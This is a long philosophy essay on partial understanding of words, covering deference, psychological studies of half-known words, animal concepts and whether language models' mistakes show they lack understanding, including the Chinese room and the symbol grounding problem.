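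The argument does not settle how many ordinary inferences someone can reject. A person who rejected nearly all of them would not recognisably be using "every", and Williamson's reasoning would not support him, because nothing would make up for his oddities. The argument also helps the pupil less than it helps Peter. Peter knows a great deal about how to use his words and has an unusual theory about one of them, while the pupil can do almost nothing with "synecdoche" except repeat it. The pupil does belong to a common practice, however, and Williamson thought that speakers within such a practice can share a word's meaning because they depend on one another, even if there is no belief they all hold.

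Rattan finds Williamson's criticisms forceful but thinks Williamson overlooks how concepts depend on norms for thinking. In Rattan's view, a norm that applies to anyone who thinks with a concept may be part of what makes it that concept. Since people can break norms that apply to them, this suggests a way to keep the connection between concepts and inferences while admitting that Peter understands "every", because he may be reasoning as he shouldn't.

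### What deference cannot explain

Most of these accounts rely on deference at some point. Greenberg argues that deference cannot explain how someone can have a concept he hasn't mastered. Many theories imply that a thinker has a concept only if he has mastered it, but their defenders make an exception for people who defer to someone who has. Greenberg considers two ways to justify this exception and rejects both.

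On one view, deferring to an expert gives a person the expert's abilities. Jerry Fodor held a view of this kind, and compared relying on an expert to using an instrument. Greenberg objects with the example of a man who cannot reliably recognise jazz but defers to a friend who can. Even if the man always changes his mind when his friend corrects him, he does not become able to recognise jazz. The friend is often somewhere else, can correct only what the man says aloud, and makes mistakes that the man will copy. A person who uses a thermometer reads it before forming an opinion about the temperature, whereas the man usually decides for himself whether he is hearing jazz and accepts any correction afterwards.

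This causes a particular problem for Fodor. In his theory, a mental symbol is about jazz if its mistaken uses depend on its connection with jazz, but that connection does not depend on the mistakes. Suppose the friend changed his appearance and the man no longer recognised him. The man would lose any connection with jazz that went through the friend, but he would go on making the same mistakes, so the mistakes do not depend on that connection.

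The other justification is that deference is a second way to have a concept, which is how Greenberg interprets Peacocke's attribution conditions. Someone who makes an inference only because an expert makes it does not find it primitively compelling, so his deference does not meet the possession condition. But then there are two unrelated ways to think with the concept of red, and Peacocke does not explain what they have in common. Greenberg adds that once a theory has an extra clause for deference, there is no principled reason to refuse further clauses for people who do not defer to anyone.

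He thinks there are many such people. A woman who masters a concept at school may gradually forget part of it without noticing, so she sees no reason to consult anyone. Judges seem to have weighed the expected benefit of a precaution against its cost before most of them had come across economic theory. When Newton developed the calculus, he had many correct thoughts about the limits of particular series, but his explanations of what a limit is were confused, and none of his contemporaries understood it better.

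Newton's case is stronger than the judges'. An internalist could say that the judges had their own rough idea of risks and costs, which later readers have described in an economist's terms. It is harder to say this about Newton, because a concept of his own would have to explain why he was right about so many limits. His case is also a problem for Recanati's operator, because nobody at the time could be x.

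Greenberg concludes that a theory of content has to explain what someone who has mastered a concept shares with someone who half-grasps it, so that both can have thoughts containing it. His answer, again, is that both are answerable to the same standard, even if only one of them can meet it. Deference is one way to become answerable to a standard, but joining in an activity or belonging to a community might be others. Greenberg suggests that Kripke's speakers need to intend to keep the reference of a name because this intention makes each of them answerable to the way earlier speakers used it.

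This handles the pupil well. If he underlined a metaphor in an exam and called it a synecdoche, his teacher would be right to mark it wrong, and he could not complain that he had meant something else by the word. But Greenberg calls his proposal only a sketch, and it seems to credit too many speakers with a concept. The man with the fruit drink is also answerable to the standard for "orangutan", as he would agree if someone showed him a picture of one. Greenberg accepts that a speaker who defers plausibly needs to know a little about the kind of thing a word refers to, and that being answerable to a standard may be only part of what it takes to have a concept. Something other than answerability must therefore supply the minimal knowledge in Peacocke's second condition.

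### Comparing the thresholds

Three possible requirements have come up repeatedly: that a speaker knows what kind of thing the word is for, intends to use it as others do, and would accept correction. The table applies them to the main cases.

| Speaker | Knows the kind of thing | Intends to use the word as others do | Would accept correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot that squawks "aluminium" | no | no | no |
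| Man who "drinks orangutans" | no | yes | yes |
| Person who knows only that Feynman was a physicist | yes | yes | yes |
| Pupil who knows that a synecdoche is a figure of speech | yes | yes | yes |
| Peter, who rejects "Every vixen is a vixen" | yes | yes | no |

Peter has heard what logicians say about "every" and still disagrees, so accepting correction can't be necessary for thinking with a word. It is better to treat acceptance as evidence of what a speaker intends, as with the arthritis patient. Someone who refuses correction might have meant something else, or he might think the dictionary is wrong, like the man who doubts what sofas are for.

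The intention distinguishes people from parrots, and it keeps Kripke's speaker referring to Feynman rather than to an aardvark. It can't be very sophisticated, because small children use words without thinking about how other people use them. But it isn't enough for having a belief that contains the concept, because the man with the fruit drink has the intention without having such a belief.

He lacks only the knowledge of what kind of thing an orangutan is. How specific this knowledge has to be is unclear, and it probably varies from word to word. This knowledge matters partly because it affects how a speaker would learn more. A pupil who knows that synecdoches are figures of speech can look for them in Cicero's sentences, while the man who thinks orangutans are a drink would look for them among drinks. The man who asks what an orangutan is does not need this knowledge, because he is only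 asking and has not yet formed any belief about orangutans that we would need to report.

A speaker can meet all three requirements and still fall short of Putnam's minimum for understanding a word. The pupil believes something, since he trusts his teacher and would write her sentence in an exam. If he knows that a synecdoche is a figure of speech, there is a good case that his belief contains the concept of a synecdoche. But he understands the word only slightly, because he could not find a synecdoche in Cicero or make one up.

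## How common is partial understanding in people, and do animals show it?

The pupil with his synecdoches and the man with his fruit drink are philosophers' examples, but psychologists have tested how often real speakers half-know the words they use. Their results suggest that partial understanding is common at every age and that people are often unaware of it.

### Words people think they don't know

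*Partial Knowledge of Word Meanings* (Durso and Shore, 1991) reports seven experiments that divided words into three groups for each participant. Participants could define their *known* words. Their *frontier* words looked familiar, but they couldn't define them. Their *unknown* words were real words that they mistakenly said were not part of the language.

People could often tell correct from incorrect uses even of the unknown words. They found frontier words more familiar, but could give comparable information about the meanings of both groups of words. How familiar a word feels is therefore a poor guide to how much someone knows about its meaning.

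Some of this knowledge is very general. In *Partial Knowledge in Vocabulary Acquisition*, Shore and Durso (1990) asked people which of two sentences used a word correctly. People did well when a general constraint on the word's meaning was enough to decide, even with words they had denied were part of the language. Such a constraint might be that the word describes people and not objects. Looking the word up in a dictionary beforehand made no difference.

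Stein and Shore's *What do we know when we claim to know nothing?* tested whether people know what kind of thing a word stands for, the knowledge that seemed to matter most for having a belief with a half-known word. In two studies, people judged which broad category a word belonged to. They were least accurate with unknown words, better with frontier words and best with known ones, so this knowledge also comes in degrees. It is not enough for having a belief, because someone who denies that "synecdoche" is a word will not sincerely assert anything with it. He therefore fails the first of Peacocke's attribution conditions, even if he would guess correctly that the word names something in language.

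Partial knowledge also helps people learn more. *The Role of Partial Knowledge in Statistical Word Learning*, by Yurovsky and colleagues, reports three experiments in which people saw several objects and heard several made-up words at once, and had to work out over many trials which word went with which object. The researchers reused the pairs that people had failed to match in one round, mixing them with new pairs in the next. People learned the old pairs faster than before and the new pairs faster too, so they had evidently learned something about the words they got wrong.

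Durso and Shore's tests connect words with other words, so they mostly measure inferential competence. A person could do well on them without being able to recognise anything the words apply to.

### Overestimating what one knows

People who half-know a word usually think they know it better than they do. Kominsky and Keil (2014), in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings*, call this the "Misplaced Meaning" effect. In their basic task, people estimated how many differences in meaning they could list between two similar words, then tried to list them. Across four experiments, children and adults overestimated their knowledge, and young children did so most. Adults accurately judged their ability on a different task about words, so general overconfidence does not explain the effect.

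Kominsky and Keil think people underestimate how much they rely on outside sources to settle exactly what a word refers to. We would expect this if Putnam was right about the division of linguistic labour. A woman who knows that a jeweller can test her ring may feel that she knows what gold is, when she really only knows whom to ask. The adults in one of the experiments were aware that outside knowledge was available, and this awareness may be related to how much they overestimated their own knowledge.

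A list records only what people can put into words, and a gamekeeper might be able to tell a stoat from a weasel without being able to explain how. Briscoe and Putnam disagree about whether experts fix a word's extension or only help others recognise what falls in it, and the experiments cannot settle this because they measure what people know. But the experiments do suggest that a theory should not require people to defer to experts consciously, since people often don't notice the gaps in their knowledge that would give them a reason to ask.

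### How many concepts of a finch are there?

People may think of different things even when they hear the same familiar noun. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023), 1,799 Americans judged similarities among ten animals or ten politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about one target word, such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", and saw each question twice. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, so they were not guessing. But two people chosen at random agreed only half the time.

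The researchers then used a statistical model to group people who answered alike. The model adds a group only when this explains the answers sufficiently better. With about 100 people per word, it produced 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician.

To estimate how many groups they had missed, they borrowed a method that ecologists use to count species. If many groups have only one member, there are probably others that nobody in the sample belongs to. In its basic form, the estimate is

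Ŝ = S + ((n − 1)/n) · f₁²/(2f₂),

where S is the number of groups in a sample of n people, f₁ is the number of groups with one member and f₂ is the number with two. Suppose that 100 people fall into ten groups, of which four have one member and two have two. The estimate is then 10 + 0.99 × 16/4, or about 14. With a further correction, the method gave up to about 50 groups for a word.

For the animals, the chance that two people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70%. Marti and colleagues also asked participants how many people in a hundred would agree with each of their answers. Participants usually guessed about two thirds, even when hardly anybody did. In a second experiment, 1,000 people said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to particular animals or politicians, and the numbers of groups were similar. Most people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but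 they disagreed about whether seals are graceful.

Marti and colleagues go too far in describing these groups as different concepts, in the sense of "concept" that matters for content. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a penguin or a whale and still apply "finch" to exactly the same birds. If one says there is a finch in the garden and the other denies it, they contradict each other. The results are better evidence about what Burge called *conceptions*, the information and associations each person would draw on to explain a word. Some of the disagreement may also be about other words, as the researchers acknowledge. Two people who differ over whether seals are graceful may have the same idea of seals and different ideas of grace.

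Still, the experiment is a problem for the view that people share a concept only if they draw the same conclusions with it. On that view, most pairs of English speakers would have different concepts of a chicken or a whale, and it would be hard to explain how they talk to each other about either.

### Children who can count to ten

Children use many words before they know exactly what those words apply to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a child who knows that "gazelle" names an animal but not which one. Toddlers also apply words too broadly, calling cats and squirrels "dog", but this doesn't necessarily mean they have a single concept covering all small furry animals. In the 1970s, Thomson and Chapman showed toddlers pairs of pictures and asked for one by name. The children often chose correctly between animals that they called by the same name. A child may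 say "dog" for a squirrel only because she has no better word.

Number words are a harder case. The psychologist Karen Wynn studied two- and three-year-olds in the early 1990s and found that many could recite the numbers in order, pointing to one toy for each, without knowing what most of them meant. If a puppet asked for five toys, such a child would grab a handful instead of counting out five. Wynn followed a group of children for seven months. They learned what "one" meant, then "two", then "three", and only after that worked out how counting gives the number of things in a set. This took them about a year.

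Wynn also showed the children two pictures at a time. A child who knew only the number word "one" could pick out the picture of four fish when the other picture showed one fish, but had to guess when it showed two or three. Wynn concluded that children know that "four" stands for a particular number before they know which one. In the terms of Stein and Shore's experiments, they know the word's category but not which member of it the word names.

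Kirsten Condry and Elizabeth Spelke (2008) reached a less generous conclusion. They tested three-year-olds who could count to ten aloud but understood only "one" or "two". These children judged that eight is more than two, but not that eight is more than four. They also did not judge that "eight" stops applying to a set when someone doubles or halves it. A child who meant a particular number by "eight" should have known that doubling the set changes the number.

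These results make the coarse reading more plausible for a three-year-old's "eight" than it was for Oscar's "aluminium". Oscar assumes that metals differ in ways he can't see, and he wants his word to mark the difference. The child does not yet seem to think there is a difference for "eight" to mark. She has almost no referential competence with the word, because she can't say which sets have eight members. Her inferential competence is little more than knowing that "eight" comes after "seven" and applies to more than two things.

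### What blind people know about colour

Locke and other empiricist philosophers thought someone born blind could not really understand colour words. Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman questioned this in *Language and Experience* (1985), a study of blind children's language. When told to look up, one blind child, Kelli, raised her hands, whereas blindfolded sighted children turned their faces up. When told she could touch an object but not look at it, she tapped it, and when told she could look, she explored it carefully with her fingers. But she held things up for her mother to see, so she didn't think other people look with their hands. She also learned that physical objects have colours while stories and ideas do not.

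Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny (2019) asked adults about the appearance of animals. They compared 20 people blind from birth with two groups of sighted people, one of 20 and one of 35. The participants ordered animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance by remembering what others tell them. Colour was the feature sighted people found easiest to put into words, so it should have been the one blind people knew best. The pattern of errors suggested that blind people instead infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, they treated bats as having skin like other mammals' but a shape like a bird's.

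Kim and other colleagues of Bedny's found in 2021 that blind people also reason well about colour. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars, and explained this in similar ways. Blind people had learned a good theory of colour but missed some particular facts about it.

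Someone born blind can therefore have considerable inferential competence with "yellow" and no ability to recognise yellow things by sight. Marconi's account allows for this combination, and it does not suggest that she has a private concept instead of the public one. If she says her front door is yellow and a neighbour tells her it's green, she was wrong about the door. She also has a clear idea of what she is missing, unlike the people who overestimate how well they can tell two words apart.

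### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

Putnam assumed that XYZ is not water, however closely it resembles water. Not everyone agrees, and researchers have run several experiments to test whether ordinary speakers apply words for natural kinds by hidden structure or by surface features.

Hidden structure matters to people. In the 1980s Frank Keil told children about a raccoon that doctors had operated on until it looked and smelled like a skunk. The youngest children said it was now a skunk, but most of those aged about nine said it was still a raccoon. But in 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt found that people's use of "water" does not match how much H₂O they think a liquid contains. They estimated that tea was 91% H₂O and salt water 83%, though we normally call only the salt water "water". One can reply that we call tea "tea" because that is more informative, which does not imply that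 it isn't mostly water.

Tobia, Newman and Knobe, in *Water is and is not H2O*, suspected that people use both criteria. They recruited 600 people online and gave each one a Twin Earth story about water, gold or tigers. In one version, the substance or animal on Twin Earth was like ours on the surface but had a different underlying nature. In the other, its appearance was different too. In the water story, for example, participants could say that it was water, that it was not, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately, in another sense, "not truly water at all". The researchers analysed the answers of the 391 people who correctly answered two questions about the story. The table shows what they chose when the appearance was the same.

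| Kind | Both, in different senses | It is one | It is not one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Water | 54% | 21% | 25% |

The answer that allows for two senses was the most popular for all three kinds, though only narrowly for tigers. When the appearance was different too, between 69% and 81% said simply that the thing was not gold, a tiger or water. In another experiment, 182 people rated their agreement with each half of the two-sense answer separately, from 1 to 7. When the appearance was the same, the average agreement was 4.7 that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind and 4.4 that there is a sense in which it doesn't.

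Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate sets of criteria and choose between them according to context. They report that people gave more weight to hidden structure in a scientific setting. They also report similar results for genetically modified organisms, and among graduate students at elite universities, so education does not seem to remove the second set of criteria.

One weakness is that the wording of the mixed answer may have nudged people towards agreeing with both halves. It was much longer than the other two answers and told people to think about what it "really means" to be water. The ratings in the second experiment are also near the middle of the scale, where people who felt unsure would put them. But the mixed answer was far less popular when the appearance was different, so participants were not choosing it just because it sounded thoughtful.

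Only about a quarter of the people who read about water said without qualification that XYZ is not water, which matters for any argument that depends on this being obvious. The results do not refute Putnam, because his argument still works for the sense of "water" that depends on hidden structure. He also supported his verdict by noting that people explain the word by pointing to a sample. In the sense that depends on appearance, the two Oscars share a concept covering both liquids, much as the coarse view says. If the word has both senses, that is some reason to think speakers have both concepts.

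The other thought experiments depend much less on this result. Burge's argument about arthritis relies on how people report a patient's beliefs rather than on hidden structure. These studies did not test such reports. It is also hard to think of a sense in which a beech is an elm, even for someone who can't tell the two trees apart.

### The dog at the foot of the tree

The people in all these experiments had a public word, however little they knew about it, whereas most animals have no words. Some dogs do learn words, and a border collie called Chaser learned the names of more than a thousand toys over three years. But a dog that chases a cat has no word for cats that it could misuse, and it can't ask an expert about trees.

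In the 1970s the philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve and barks up at the oak. Malcolm thought it quite right to say that the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

Donald Davidson disagreed in *Rational Animals* (1982). If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We can usually answer such questions about a person by asking him, but Davidson thought there was no way to answer them for the dog. He also doubted that the dog could think of anything as a tree unless it had many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and have leaves or needles. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but without many of them there would be no reason to say that a belief was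 about a tree.

Stephen Stich had raised a similar doubt in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1979). When a dog digs in the yard where it buried a bone, we say it believes there is a bone there. But the dog doesn't know that bones are parts of skeletons, and a convincing plastic bone might satisfy it just as well. Stich held that we are comfortable saying exactly what a believer believes only if it has a network of other beliefs much like ours. He was torn about what followed, because beliefs and desires seem to explain the dog's behaviour perfectly well. He later proposed that when we report a belief, we compare the believer's state with one of our own. How similar the two must be depends on the conversation, so "it thinks there's a bone there" may be fine when we are watching the dog dig but misleading in an anatomy class.

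Davidson's point about general beliefs has much less force against people. The pupil knows hardly anything about synecdoches, but we can still credit him with a belief about them because he relies on his teacher's word. The dog can't borrow the concept of a tree in this way. Any concept it has here is probably its own and coarser than ours, perhaps covering trees, telegraph poles and anything else a cat can climb to get out of reach. The strongest objections to the coarse view of Oscar don't apply to the dog, because it never asks anyone a question or says that it was wrong.

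Davidson had a further argument that does not depend on saying what the dog thinks. He held that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. If I think there is a coin in my pocket and find none, I am surprised, and Davidson took surprise to involve recognising that my belief was false. A dog can be startled without recognising this. But young children may not recognise it either. Many three-year-olds fail tests of whether they understand that someone can have a false belief, yet it is hard to doubt that they believe there is juice in the fridge. A creature can also revise a belief when things turn out differently without thinking about its beliefs.

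### Does a content have to fit into English?

In *Why We Can't Say What Animals Think* (2013), Jacob Beck asks why, if animals really have states with content, nobody can say precisely what the contents are. A missing word would be easy to supply, as "moluminium" shows. Beck thinks the best explanation is likely to be that animal minds represent things in a different format from human language. Maps also have a different format from language. A map has content, because it can be accurate or inaccurate, but any sentence about the same streets will either leave out something the map shows or add something it doesn't.

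Animals' sense of number illustrates the idea. In the 1950s Francis Mechner trained rats to press one lever a certain number of times before pressing another. Their totals clustered a little above the required number and spread out more widely as it grew. Psychologists who study such tasks often find that the spread is roughly proportional to the number:

σ(n) = w · n.

Here n is the number, σ(n) is the standard deviation of the animal's responses, and w is a constant that measures how imprecise the animal is. If w is 0.2, the standard deviation is 1.6 presses when n is 8 and 3.2 presses when n is 16.

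The formula describes what such a rat represents better than "eight", "between seven and nine" or "about eight" does. The rat often confuses eight with nine, so it does not represent eight exactly. "Between seven and nine" sets sharp limits that match nothing in the rat. "About eight" is closer, but it suggests that the rat has the exact number in mind and is allowing for error. The difficulty of reporting what the rat represents therefore comes partly from ordinary that-clauses, and scientists can reduce it by using other means of description.

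Colin Allen's *The Geometry of Partial Understanding* (2013) suggests that we may only partly understand an animal's mind. Geometrical theories of concepts, such as Peter Gärdenfors's, help to explain how, because they treat a concept as a region in a space where similar things lie close together. A dog's space would presumably have many more dimensions for smell than ours and fewer for colour. Its region for trees might overlap with ours without matching it, and we could then partly understand the dog's thought, as someone may partly understand a foreign word that has no exact equivalent.

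Comparing animals with people in this way requires evidence that the animal has a concept at all. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Concepts*, animal researchers who use the word "concept" often want to know whether an animal's responses extend to a whole category, or whether it can learn abstract categories such as same and different. In the 1970s Richard Herrnstein and his colleagues trained pigeons to peck at photographs with trees in them, and the pigeons went on to sort photographs they had never seen. This looks like referential competence without a word, although sorting can depend on superficial features. When Michael D'Amato and Paul van Sant taught monkeys to pick out pictures of people, the monkeys also picked some pictures with a patch of red, including one of a piece of watermelon.

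Allen had already proposed a more demanding test in 1999. He thought it reasonable to credit an animal with a concept of a kind of thing if it can distinguish such things from others, detect some of its own mistakes in doing so, and improve as a result. By this test, an animal can be wrong about a kind of thing even though no speaker can correct it. There is some evidence that monkeys keep track of how reliable they are. Robert Hampton (2001) let two rhesus monkeys decline a memory test for a smaller reward, and they did better on the tests they chose to take than on those they had to take. The experiment tested memory rather than the ability to distinguish kinds of thing, so it shows only that an animal without language can do part of what Allen's test requires.

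None of this tells us exactly what Malcolm's dog believes, but the human cases show that a creature can have a belief even when we cannot say exactly what it is. Segal thought that no English word fits the arthritis patient's concept, but he did not conclude that the patient believes nothing about his thigh. Similarly, Oscar would be wrong to call a steel pan "aluminium" whether his concept is of aluminium or of moluminium. The dog may think of the oak as an oak, as a tree or just as something too tall to jump, but in each case it wrongly believes that the cat is up there.

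The doubts would be more serious if nothing the dog did could count as a mistake, or if the descriptions differed on most situations the dog encounters. But they differ mainly on cases that rarely matter to a dog, such as whether a telegraph pole is the same sort of thing as an oak. An experimenter could test some of these cases by changing what the cat climbs and watching where the dog looks next. These tests wouldn't show that the dog thinks of the oak as an oak, and it probably doesn't.

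## Does partial understanding in people answer the case against machine understanding?

Malcolm's dog has no words, only behaviour for us to explain, whereas a language model does nearly everything by producing text. Many people doubt that a language model understands anything, and one reason they give is that it makes mistakes no competent speaker would make. It may define "synecdoche" correctly and then give a metaphor as an example. They conclude that it was never thinking about synecdoches, or about anything else.

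The human cases answer this objection:

1. Some people have gaps and errors in their grasp of a word, but still have genuine intentional states that they express with it.
2. So gaps and errors in a speaker's grasp of a word do not by themselves show that the speaker has no intentional states.
3. The objection relies only on gaps and errors in the machine's grasp of its words.
4. So the objection does not show that the machine has no intentional states.

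The first step does not depend on externalism, because Burge and Crane both accept that the patient believes something about his thigh. They disagree about whether that belief contains the concept of arthritis, as Burge thinks, or the concept of tharthritis, as Crane thinks.

The argument defeats only one objection and gives no reason to think that any machine has intentional states. A worn recording of "my pan is aluminium" also has gaps, but the recorder believes nothing. The patient's worry and his visit to the doctor, not his mistake, are the evidence that he has a belief, and we would need separate evidence that a machine has one.

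Errors can still be evidence about what a speaker thinks. A machine that made a mistake as large as that of the man who thought "orangutan" meant a fruit drink might lack the concept of an orangutan, but even that man has a belief about his breakfast.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding, from Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), is about a machine whose answers contain no mistakes. Searle was responding to a program by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate it, but people say that he didn't. The program could give the same answer because it stored information about what normally happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally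 understood the story.

Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with a large amount of Chinese writing, which he can't read and might not even be able to tell from Japanese. He follows rules in English for which Chinese symbols to hand out when he receives others, and he identifies them all by shape alone. He doesn't know that the people outside call some of these symbols "questions" and the ones he hands back "answers". Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. A computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so he concluded that it understands nothing either.

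The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* puts the argument in terms of a program C for conversing in Chinese. Strong AI implies that for some such program,

∀s (s runs C → s understands Chinese),

where s can be any system, including a person. If Searle could run any such program without understanding Chinese, the claim is false. It doesn't follow that nothing that runs C understands Chinese, only that running C is not enough. Searle himself said that brains are machines, and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could think.

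Searle agreed with critics who had told him that understanding comes in degrees. He said he understands stories in English, understands them less well in French and even less in German, and doesn't understand them at all in Chinese. But he put the computer in the same class as his car and his adding machine, and wrote that its understanding is not "partial or incomplete; it is zero".

In a note to the paper, Searle explains why degrees of understanding did not worry him. He writes that "understanding" implies both having intentional states and having true or successful ones, and that his argument concerns only whether the computer has such states at all. The argument from partial understanding therefore does not affect his position. When Searle misreads a German story, he has a false belief about it, but he thinks the computer has no beliefs that could be false.

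The room itself is weaker support for the claim that the computer has zero understanding. According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the notes and the stock of symbols, and the system may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise everything and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

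In David Cole's answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The replies don't give Searle's height or his breakfast, and his memories and opinions have no influence on them. So if running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone other than Searle, even if both depend on the same brain. This doesn't prove that anyone else is there, but it shows that we can't find out by asking Searle whether he understands Chinese.

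### Original and derived intentionality

Searle's deeper claim is about where symbols get their meaning. The printed sentence "my pan is aluminium" is about a pan only because people write and read such sentences. It has *derived intentionality*, which means that it is about something because thinkers use or interpret it. The woman's belief about her pan has *original intentionality*, since it would be about her pan even if nobody interpreted it. Searle held that whatever intentionality computers seem to have exists only in the minds of the people who program and use them. He suggested that we say an automatic door "knows" when to open because we extend our own purposes to our tools.

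People also borrow meanings, but they don't depend on others in the way a printed sentence depends on its readers. A pupil who repeats that Cicero's prose is full of synecdoches relies on his teacher for the meaning of the word. The teacher helps to determine what the pupil believes, but the pupil would still have his belief if everyone stopped paying attention to him. A printed sentence is about something only because of its readers. Burge's patient and Putnam, in his elm example, are like the pupil. These cases show how other people can contribute to the content of a thought, but each begins with someone who already has thoughts.

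According to the *robot reply*, connecting the computer to cameras and mechanical limbs could give its symbols more than borrowed meaning. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, but he doesn't know this, and he still understands none of them. Jerry Fodor objected that a man shuffling symbols inside a robot provides the wrong kind of causal connection between the symbols and the world, and that another kind might succeed.

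Externalism gives Fodor's side some support. Searle tests a theory of mind by asking what it would be like for him if his own mind worked as the theory says. Oscar can't tell by reflection that his word applies to aluminium and not to molybdenum, so reflection may be a poor way to discover what a symbol is about. But Oscar at least knows that he is thinking about some metal, while Searle in the robot thinks only about shapes and rules. Externalists explain what makes a thought be about one thing rather than another, but they need a further argument to show that a robot with the right connections would have thoughts.

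### Dennett's child

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett denied that there is a sharp boundary between representing nothing and representing a little. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) defended the view that to have beliefs is to be a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as a rational agent. A thermostat hardly qualifies. It would work just as well in a water tank as in a living room, so very little makes its state about a room. But suppose we add an eye that detects people shivering, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and some knowledge of geography. Each addition leaves fewer things that its states could be about, and Dennett thought there was no single point at which it began to represent the world.

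He similarly described a mind that understands as made of parts that understand less, which are made of parts that understand less still, down to parts so simple that an ordinary mechanism could do their work. On this view, we should expect the man in the room to know no Chinese, because he is one of the parts. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland likewise pointed out that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English, although the whole brain does.

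Dennett applied the idea to belief in a recorded talk, Big Think's *Who's Your Daddy?* A five-year-old who says "Daddy is a doctor" may not know what doctors do, that they need a licence, or how a doctor differs from a quack. She is sure that her father is a doctor, but Dennett thought she knows too little about doctors to believe it fully. He concluded that belief comes in degrees because comprehension does, and that it isn't clear that anybody ever believes anything fully.

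Dennett's example of the child who says her father is a doctor doesn't show that beliefs can be partial. She only partly understands the word "doctor", but we can describe her as having a whole belief that contains a partly mastered concept. If another child says her father is a plumber, she will contradict him, and if her father has been lying about his job, she is wrong. The belief itself doesn't seem to be only partly present. Dennett has a better case in the development of a baby, who has no beliefs about doctors and later has some, though they didn't begin on any particular day.

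Even if belief comes in degrees, some things may have none, just as people can be more or less rich and some have no money at all. Someone who accepts Dennett's picture still has to show that a given machine has any beliefs. Searle objected to the computer scientist John McCarthy's claim that machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs. He thought that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, but he admitted that he was asserting this without argument. His view is plausible about thermostats, but it is less help with the far more complicated systems that people disagree about.

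### One word or every word

The human cases differ from the machine's in how much else the speaker understands, and this matters more than the number of mistakes. Burge's patient misunderstands "arthritis", but he understands "doctor", "painful", "wrist" and thousands of other words, and he has felt pain in his own wrists. Critics say the machine has no such grounding for any of its words.

From the fact that a speaker can half-understand any given word, it doesn't follow that a speaker could half-understand all of them at once. If H(w) means that a speaker only half-understands the word w, and ◇ means "it is possible that", then

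∀w ◇H(w) does not entail ◇∀w H(w).

A speaker might be able to half-understand any one word but not all of them, just as any runner in a race could finish behind somebody else but they can't all do so. The pupil can get by with almost no grasp of "synecdoche" because he knows what prose and teachers are. Davidson thought that nobody could have a belief about trees without many other beliefs.

It is possible to understand every one of your words only partially, if most of them have some connection with what you perceive and do. A two-year-old probably has an imperfect grasp of nearly every word she uses. She calls squirrels "dog" and doesn't know that milk comes from cows. Yet she plainly wants and believes things, and we can often tell what she means, because her words are connected with what she sees, eats and reaches for.

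Marconi's terms express the critics' complaint better. The child knows too little about each word, but she has some referential competence with many of them. A model trained only on text might have a great deal of inferential competence but be unable to recognise what any of its words apply to. A person born blind lacks this ability only for some words, such as those for colours, and has other senses to rely on. The patients with brain damage who lost much of their ability to name things had spent decades among those things.

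### The learner with only a dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad described two learners who try to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. The first already speaks another language. Each word she looks up leads only to more Chinese words, so her task is very hard, but perhaps not hopeless, since scholars have deciphered ancient scripts. Harnad thought they could do this because they already had a first language and experience of the world. The second learner has no language and tries to learn Chinese as her first. Harnad thought this was impossible, and that a mind that was nothing but a system of symbols would be in her position. The *symbol grounding problem* is the question of how symbols could get their meaning from anything except more symbols.

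A little arithmetic of sets shows why it matters whether the learner has a few words or none. Let G₀ be the words she understands before she opens the dictionary. At each step she learns every word whose definition contains only words she already knows:

Gₙ₊₁ = Gₙ ∪ {w : every word in the definition of w is in Gₙ}.

A learner who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes", and can then use "zebra" to learn other words. But if G₀, the set of words she understands at the start, is empty, so is every later Gₙ, because every definition contains at least one word. Harnad makes the same point in *Interview on Symbol Grounding*, saying that definitions are meaningless to someone who doesn't already know what some of the words mean. Once she knows some, she can learn the rest from words alone.

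Harnad's solution was to give the learner a starting set of words through the senses. She would form internal copies of what horses look like, learn which features distinguish horses from other animals, and attach the name "horse" to those features. He suggested that neural networks could learn the distinguishing features from examples.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's argument was directed only at the older kind of AI, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules, whereas Searle's also covered neural networks. Language models are neural networks, but the networks Harnad had in mind would learn from sights and sounds. A network that learns only from text still has no starting set of that kind, so switching from rules to neural networks does not remove the difficulty.

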